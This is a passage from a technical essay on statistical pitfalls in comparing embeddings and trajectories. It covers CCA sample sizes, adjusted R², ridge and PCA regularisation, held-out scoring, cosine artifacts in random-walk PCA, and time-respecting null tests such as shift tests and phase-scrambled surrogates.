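The number of samples needed depends on the strength of the true relation and on what the analyst wants to know. In the simulations, a true correlation of 0.3 required about 50 samples per variable to meet a strict criterion. This was at least a 90% chance of detecting the relation, and at most 10% error in the correlation, the canonical directions and the scores derived from them.

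Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, reached a lower figure with real data. They used brain scans and cognitive test results from 40,514 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reduced each to 20 principal components. They then fitted CCA to samples of between 50 and 20,257 people and tested each fit on people who were not in its sample.

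With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 on the fitted data and −0.03 on the new data. Removing confounding variables probably contributed to the perfect score. Before the analysis, the researchers had subtracted from both sides whatever they could predict from 18 such variables, including sex, weight and blood pressure. Each variable removed this way uses up one direction, as centring does, so 50 people leave at most 31 directions instead of 49. Two sets of 20 components must overlap when there are only 31 directions. When analysts remove confounds from both embeddings, they should also reduce the n − 1 in the chance formulas by one for each variable removed.

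Wang and colleagues found that with 487 people, the correlations on new data clearly exceeded those from shuffled data in all four groups they examined. They conclude that about 500 people, or about 12 per component, are enough for this analysis. This is lower than the earlier recommendation of 50 per component partly because it is based on detecting the relation rather than estimating its strength accurately. In healthy participants, the average correlation on new data was 0.15 with 487 people and 0.27 at the largest sample size, so the smaller sample underestimated the relation by almost half. The number of people needed also varied by group. People with a history of psychoactive substance use reached a correlation of 0.24 with 487 participants, while the healthy group needed 1,116 to reach that level.

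### Adjusting the score

For regression, the simplest remedy is the adjusted R²,

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 1 − d).

For unrelated data, the expected R² is d/(n − 1), which adjusted R² converts to 0. With 21 points, an R² of 0.50 becomes 0.33 in five dimensions and 0 in ten, where 0.50 is the value expected by chance.

Adjusting R² corrects its average but amplifies its noise. With 15 dimensions, the adjustment multiplies random fluctuations in R² by four, and from 20 dimensions on it is undefined. It also assumes that the analyst fixed the variables in advance, so it would not have corrected for choosing 150 of the 37,675 connections. Repeating that choice on shuffled data, as Gröger and colleagues do for the best pair of layers, does correct for it.

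### Limiting the fit

A ridge penalty makes the alignment map itself less flexible. Instead of minimising only the squared error ‖Y − XB‖², the analyst minimises

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²,

which discourages large coefficients. The solution is B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. If s is the singular value of X for one of its principal directions, the penalty multiplies that direction's contribution by s²/(s² + λ). A direction with s² = 9λ keeps 90% of its contribution, and one with s² = λ/9 keeps only 10%. Adding up these fractions gives an effective number of dimensions, which can be far smaller than d.

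The ridge penalty biases the fit against directions with little variance, even if they carry real agreement. Stretching an axis of X now changes the score, so a ridge fit is no longer invariant to every linear map. The analyst must also choose λ without looking at the points used for the final score. Choosing λ to maximise the reported agreement would bring back the selection problem in another form.

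Adding a constant to the variance of each direction before whitening regularizes CCA in the same way. *Independence test for high dimensional data based on regularized canonical correlation coefficients* (2015) uses the resulting correlations to test whether two large sets of variables are related. With a very large constant, the whitening disappears and the method finds directions with the highest covariance instead of the highest correlation. It is then called partial least squares and works from XᵀY, like a Procrustes fit.

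Helmer and colleagues found that when samples were small, that method often gave directions that were similar from one sample to the next but far from the true ones, because they were biased towards the first principal component of each dataset. An analyst who gets the same directions from different samples may therefore have found only the largest component each time. They also tried a sparse form of CCA, which pushes many weights to zero, and observed that its advantage might depend on the true pattern of weights.

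### Reducing the dimensions first

Reducing both embeddings with principal component analysis before the fit lowers the R² expected for unrelated data. With 21 points, going from 15 dimensions to five lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25. Unlike the selection in the depression study, this step doesn't use the agreement being measured, because the analyst computes the components of each embedding without using the other.

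But the shared signal may lie in the discarded components. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, note that dimension reduction raises the number of subjects per variable but risks losing information. They compared CCA results across random subgroups of 468 people from a set of 936, while varying the number of imaging components. Stable results required both a high ratio of subjects to variables and a strong relation between the two sets of variables.

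The best number of components varies between datasets. In the UK Biobank data, Helmer and colleagues found that the correlation rose with the number of components, up to about 10 for behaviour and between 20 and 40 for imaging. In another dataset of about 950 people, the cross-validated correlation was higher with 68 imaging and 32 behavioural components than with 100 of each.

### Fitting on some points and scoring on others

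Scoring on held-out points is the most direct way to remove the benefit of overfitting, provided that every data-dependent step, including centring, variable selection and any principal components, uses only the fitting points. If Dinga and colleagues had selected the 150 connections using all 187 patients and cross-validated only the CCA, the test patients would have influenced the selection and the correlation might have stayed well above zero.

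Held-out scores tend to be too low because a map fitted to few points is inaccurate and predicts held-out points poorly, even when the two embeddings are related. Helmer and colleagues found in CCA simulations that cross-validated correlations fell below the true value by about as much as correlations computed on the fitted data exceeded it. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true correlation.

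For regression, the chance level of a held-out R² is below zero. If an analyst fits an unrestricted linear map to 21 unrelated points and scores it on many new ones, the expected R² is about −0.17 in two dimensions and −1.2 in ten, because the fitted coefficients add noise to every prediction. A held-out R² of 0 in ten dimensions is therefore much better than chance. For correlations, the chance level is zero, since unrelated columns have an average correlation of zero on new points.

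Splitting also leaves fewer points for both fitting and testing. With only 13 items, as in the German maps of work values, an analyst might fit on nine and score on four, and could learn very little from so small a test. Cross-validation reduces the problem by using every point for testing once, but each fit still uses fewer points than the full set.

With thousands of points, a held-out fit can show whether two embeddings agree, even in hundreds of dimensions. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained three ResNet-18 image networks from different seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For every test image, they recorded the 512 outputs of the last layer before the classifier. They then correlated each dimension in one network with the same-numbered dimension in another and averaged over all 512. This average, which they call per-dimension reliability, was 0.003,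 so dimension 17 in one network, for example, was practically unrelated to dimension 17 in another.

They then fitted a Procrustes rotation or reflection on a random half of the test images and applied it to the other half, where the average correlation rose to 0.813. It stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they varied the share of images used for fitting from 25% to 75%. Serious overfitting should have made the result noticeably worse when they fitted on fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure raised the average from 0.005 to 0.902.

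CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the fit used about 5,000 points in 512 dimensions. By the chance formula, unrelated embeddings of that size would reach an r of about 0.27 on the fitted images but average zero on the other half, so the rotation's flexibility can't explain the 0.813. A comparison without any alignment supports this. Li and Ni correlated the distances between random pairs of held-out images in the two networks and got 0.823.

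The experiment covers one architecture and three seeds per dataset, so other networks may agree less. But the measure is fairly demanding, because Li and Ni scaled every dimension to the same variance before the fit and weighted them equally in the average. A good match in a few large components alone could not have produced 0.813.

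## Smooth trajectories that agree without a shared cause

Li and Ni could hold out random test images because the photographs, unlike successive points on a path, didn't depend on one another. Two paths can agree closely even if they share only the time order of their points.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated an extreme case, a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, with each step in a random direction. They plotted the path on its leading principal components. The first component traced half a cosine wave from the start of the walk to the end, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. The curves generally differed from the formula by less than the width of the plotted lines. The first two components, plotted against each other, form a parabola.

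### Why the curves are cosines

The shape follows from five steps, none of which depends on where the walk happened to go:

1. Write the walk as a table X with one row per moment. Let S be the square matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it. Multiplying X by S subtracts from each row the row before, so SX = R, the table of steps. The inverse S⁻¹ has ones on and below the diagonal and adds the steps up again, so X = S⁻¹R.
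2. The dot products between all positions are XXᵀ = S⁻¹RRᵀS⁻ᵀ. With far more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost at right angles to each other and almost equally long. If their typical length is 1, RRᵀ is nearly the identity matrix.
3. XXᵀ is therefore close to S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ, which contains no data at all. Its entry for moments s and t is the smaller of the two numbers, because that is how many steps the two positions have in common.
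4. The inverse of this matrix, SᵀS, has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side, except in one corner. Multiplying a list by it doubles each value and subtracts the two neighbours. A cosine survives this unchanged except in size, since 2 cos a − cos(a − h) − cos(a + h) = 2(1 − cos h) cos a. After centring, the eigenvectors are the cosines with h = πk/n.
5. The position on component k at moment t is therefore proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²) for a long walk.

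The walk moved equally in all 10,000 directions, but the first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. An analyst who saw only these percentages might conclude that the process was nearly two-dimensional.

The walks have almost the same shape even before projection. Their steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the distance between the positions at moments s and t is close to √|s − t| in every such walk. The projection alone therefore doesn't create the agreement between them.

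The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps. With 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but still recognisable. If the walk is also pulled back towards the origin, the curves eventually disappear. Over 1,000 steps, they began to deviate visibly when the pull removed a thousandth of the distance from the origin at each step, and were unrecognisable when it removed a tenth.

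### Paths of networks in training

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the walk with the parameters of two models, recorded at successive training steps. One was a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the other was the image network ResNet-50-v2, trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They first projected ResNet-50-v2's parameters, about 25 million in total, at random into 30,000 dimensions.

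In the middle of training, ResNet's path looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component held more variance, as it would in a random walk with a steady drift. The linear classifier at first moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk, but by the middle of training it behaved more like a random walk pulled towards a fixed point.

These were paths of parameters, so they don't show how a layer's activations on test pictures would look. But the derivation applies to any path made of many nearly unrelated steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of transformers over training and likewise warns that a turning point in such a plot may be only the turning point of a cosine. The paper treats one trend as meaningful only because it matched a separate measurement, the loss on unfamiliar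 data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn that raises a similar concern for neuroscience.

### Two unrelated walks, nearly perfect scores

Suppose an analyst generates two walks of this kind separately, reduces each to two components and pairs the points by step number. Both plots show the same parabola, except that either axis may be flipped.

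A Procrustes fit that allows reflections gives an r close to 1, but without reflections r would be about 0.6 for half of all pairs. R² is close to 1 in both directions, whereas the formula for independent points gives a chance R² of 0.002. Both canonical correlations are roughly estimated to be above 0.99. A point's nearest neighbours in both plots are mostly the steps just before and after it, so neighbour overlap, trustworthiness and continuity are also high.

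This matters beyond simulated data, because reducing two datasets separately and then aligning them is common. For example, one of the measures in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reduces each neural population's activity over time to its own 15 principal components before a Procrustes comparison.

The analysis can also add smoothness that the data didn't have. Gonzalez-Castillo, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold learning for fMRI time-varying functional connectivity*, mapped a 25-minute brain scan during which one person alternated between four tasks. Each point summarised a window of 30 successive images, and each window started one image after the last, so consecutive points shared 29 of their 30 images. The map had 988 points, but only 33 windows would fit into the scan without overlapping. With 90 neighbours per point, the map had four corners, one for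 each task, and the path through the points visited each corner twice. With 20 neighbours, it was a "spaghetti-like" thread that showed only which windows followed each other. Two such threads from different people could agree well on neighbour scores whatever tasks the people had done.

### Shuffling single moments

The two walks would appear related under the permutation test from the earlier sections. Each shuffle turns one parabola into a random sequence of jumps, which no linear map can fit to the other. The true pairing would fit better than all 999 shuffles, giving a p-value of 0.001. Almost any pair of smooth curves would give the same result, so the test shows only that both paths are smooth. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains that shuffling destroys the dependence between successive values, so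 the shuffled correlations are often too weak and false positives too frequent.

Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, measured this effect with real recordings, though for single signals rather than embeddings. They recorded the brain waves of 121 people listening to a story, reconstructed features of the speech from the recordings, and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. They estimated the chance distribution in four ways, and shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution.

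They also found that one of the highest correlations was for the loudness curve filtered to between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which contains almost no information about speech. The filtered curve is nearly a pure wave, so a reconstruction only has to get its timing right. They note that CCA tends to favour very slow components for a similar reason. When two embeddings contain both slow and fast directions, the highest canonical correlations may therefore come from the slow ones, where chance agreement is also highest.

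### Holding out random moments

Testing on randomly held-out points doesn't solve the problem either. If an analyst holds out a random fifth of the moments on a path, about 96% of the held-out moments still have an adjacent moment in the fitting set, so predicting them requires little more than interpolation.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much this can matter. Earlier studies used language models' internal activations to predict brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence. They split sentences randomly between the fitting and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both.

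A rival predictor with no information about language gave each sentence numbers similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of any other passage. Under random splits, this predictor beat GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, in both experiments. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

Holding out whole passages instead nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Middle layers now scored best, whereas early and late layers had scored best under random splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. So the random splits had both raised the scores and changed which layers seemed most like the brain.

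### How many independent points there are

A rough correction replaces n with an effective number of points. If the correlation between successive values is a in one series and b in the other, and both fade geometrically with time, it is about

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

For 1,000 moments with a = b = 0.95, this gives an effective sample size of 51. Two unrelated series of this kind typically correlate at about ±0.14, compared with ±0.03 for series of 1,000 independent points. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore 1.4 standard deviations from zero instead of 6.3.

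The effective number can replace n in the earlier chance formulas. With 51 effective points, the R² expected between unrelated three-dimensional embeddings rises from 0.003 to about 0.06. In ten dimensions it rises from 0.01 to 0.20, and the approximate upper limit for the largest canonical correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.80. These figures are rough because the columns of an embedding may differ in smoothness. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) derives proper tests on the same principle for several linear measures. It also shows that, with limited data, fitting a time-series model to remove autocorrelation isn't enough by itself.

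If neighbouring bins in the CEBRA rat embeddings correlated at 0.95, the 200 bins would be equivalent to about ten independent points, and the baseline R² would rise from 0.015 to about 0.33. CEBRA-Time's 0.771 would still be well above that, but by a much smaller margin, and chance scores vary widely with so few points.

A general version of the formula, which uses the variances of the cosine components, gives about 2.5 effective points for two random walks, whether they have a thousand steps or a million. The approximation is crude at such small numbers, but the typical chance correlation doesn't shrink as the walks get longer.

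### Comparisons that respect time

A better comparison keeps the smoothness and removes only the relation in question. The usual options differ in what else they keep:

| Comparison | What stays intact | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trials or runs held out | Every trial | Whether the alignment map works on new trials |
| Trials paired with the wrong trials | Each trial's path and timing | Whether agreement depends on events in a particular trial |
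| Conditions shuffled | The time course common to all conditions | Whether agreement depends on the condition |
| One path shifted in time | The order of moments | Whether agreement depends on the exact alignment |
| Surrogate paths | Smoothness | Whether the paths agree more than random curves of equal smoothness |

Holding out whole trials prevents interpolation between neighbouring moments, but it doesn't remove a time course that every trial shares, such as the rise and fall of activity around each reach. That shared time course alone can make a map fitted on some trials work on the others. With a single long path, the analyst can hold out the last part, but must then compute the principal components without it. Components computed from two entire random walks are cosines throughout, so a map fitted on the first 80% also fits the rest. If the components are computed from only the first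 80%, later steps are nearly at right angles to them and the systematic agreement disappears.

When two systems go through the same trials together, Yuan and Shou recommend comparing their agreement within trials with their agreement between different trials. Geirnaert and colleagues prefer a similar method for long recordings, pairing each reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story. This speech has natural variations in smoothness, which artificial signals may lack. It must come from far enough away not to resemble the original segment.

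Shuffling conditions, as Safaie and colleagues did with kinds of reach, leaves the shared rise and fall in place. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* uses a related control that inverts each electrode's activity for half the conditions. This keeps each response as complex as before but disrupts the relations between electrodes. The rotating patterns found in the original data largely disappeared, so the method had not simply produced them from any complex signal.

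Comparing conditions within each moment also excludes the shared time course. One measure in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* takes the distances between all pairs of conditions at each moment, computes the rank correlation between the two systems' distances, and averages it over moments. A drift that shifts all conditions equally doesn't change those distances.

**Time shifts.** A circular shift moves one path along in time and attaches the part that runs off the end to the beginning. The path stays smooth except at the join. Small shifts barely change a slow signal, so the scores can stay high after shifting. Geirnaert and colleagues estimate that 100 usable shifts of the speech loudness curve require at least 4.25 minutes of data. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* excludes shifts under a minute, which is twice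 the length of its overlapping windows, and notes that a slow drift over the session creates a jump at the join.

Yuan and Shou avoid the join by shortening one path:

1. Remove r moments from each end of X.
2. Slide a window of the same length along Y, from r moments too early to r moments too late, and compute the score at each of the 2r + 1 positions. If the score involves an alignment map, refit it each time.
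3. Let B be the number of positions that score at least as high as the true alignment, including the true alignment itself.
4. Calculate u = B/(r + 1), and reject independence at the 5% level if u is at most 0.05.

With 1,000 moments and r = 99, X keeps 802 moments, and the true alignment must be among the best five of 199. Dividing by r + 1 instead of 2r + 1 accounts for neighbouring shifts being nearly identical. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes an equivalent test, and both tests work with any score. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) proves related guarantees for finding simultaneous events, such as a gravitational wave that reaches two detectors.

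The guarantee requires the shifted series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In simulations, every rival test exceeded the 5% false-positive rate on at least one stationary system, while the new test never did. It also did well on one-dimensional random walks, which aren't stationary, but this may not carry over to plots of principal components. PCA lines up both parabolas with the start and end of the recording. Two unrelated walks therefore agree best near the true alignment, as related paths would, and a shift test could falsely detect a relation between them.

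A surrogate is an artificial path generated under the assumption being tested. Phase scrambling splits a path into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. This preserves the power spectrum, and therefore how strongly values correlate across time. Using the same shifts for every column of an embedding also preserves the correlations between columns. In *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026), a model that reconstructs one electrode's signal from others did substantially worse on phase-scrambled data than on real recordings, so the signals' smoothness alone couldn't explain its performance.

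Phase scrambling assumes a stationary process with Gaussian values, so a path with sudden jumps may differ from its surrogates for reasons unrelated to the other path. An analyst could instead simulate random walks with the same typical step size. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) distinguishes such surrogates, which are simulated from a fitted model, from constrained surrogates, whose fitted parameters match those of the original data. Constrained surrogates allow exact tests even for short samples, but these tests apply only to the model the analyst has chosen.

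Training runs are a difficult case for both shifts and phase scrambling, because a network moves quickly at first and more slowly later. A better comparison may be real runs with the same architecture and schedule but shuffled labels, with their paths reduced and aligned in the same way. If two ordinary runs agree no more closely than an ordinary run and a shuffled-label run, their agreement is not evidence that they learned the same thing.
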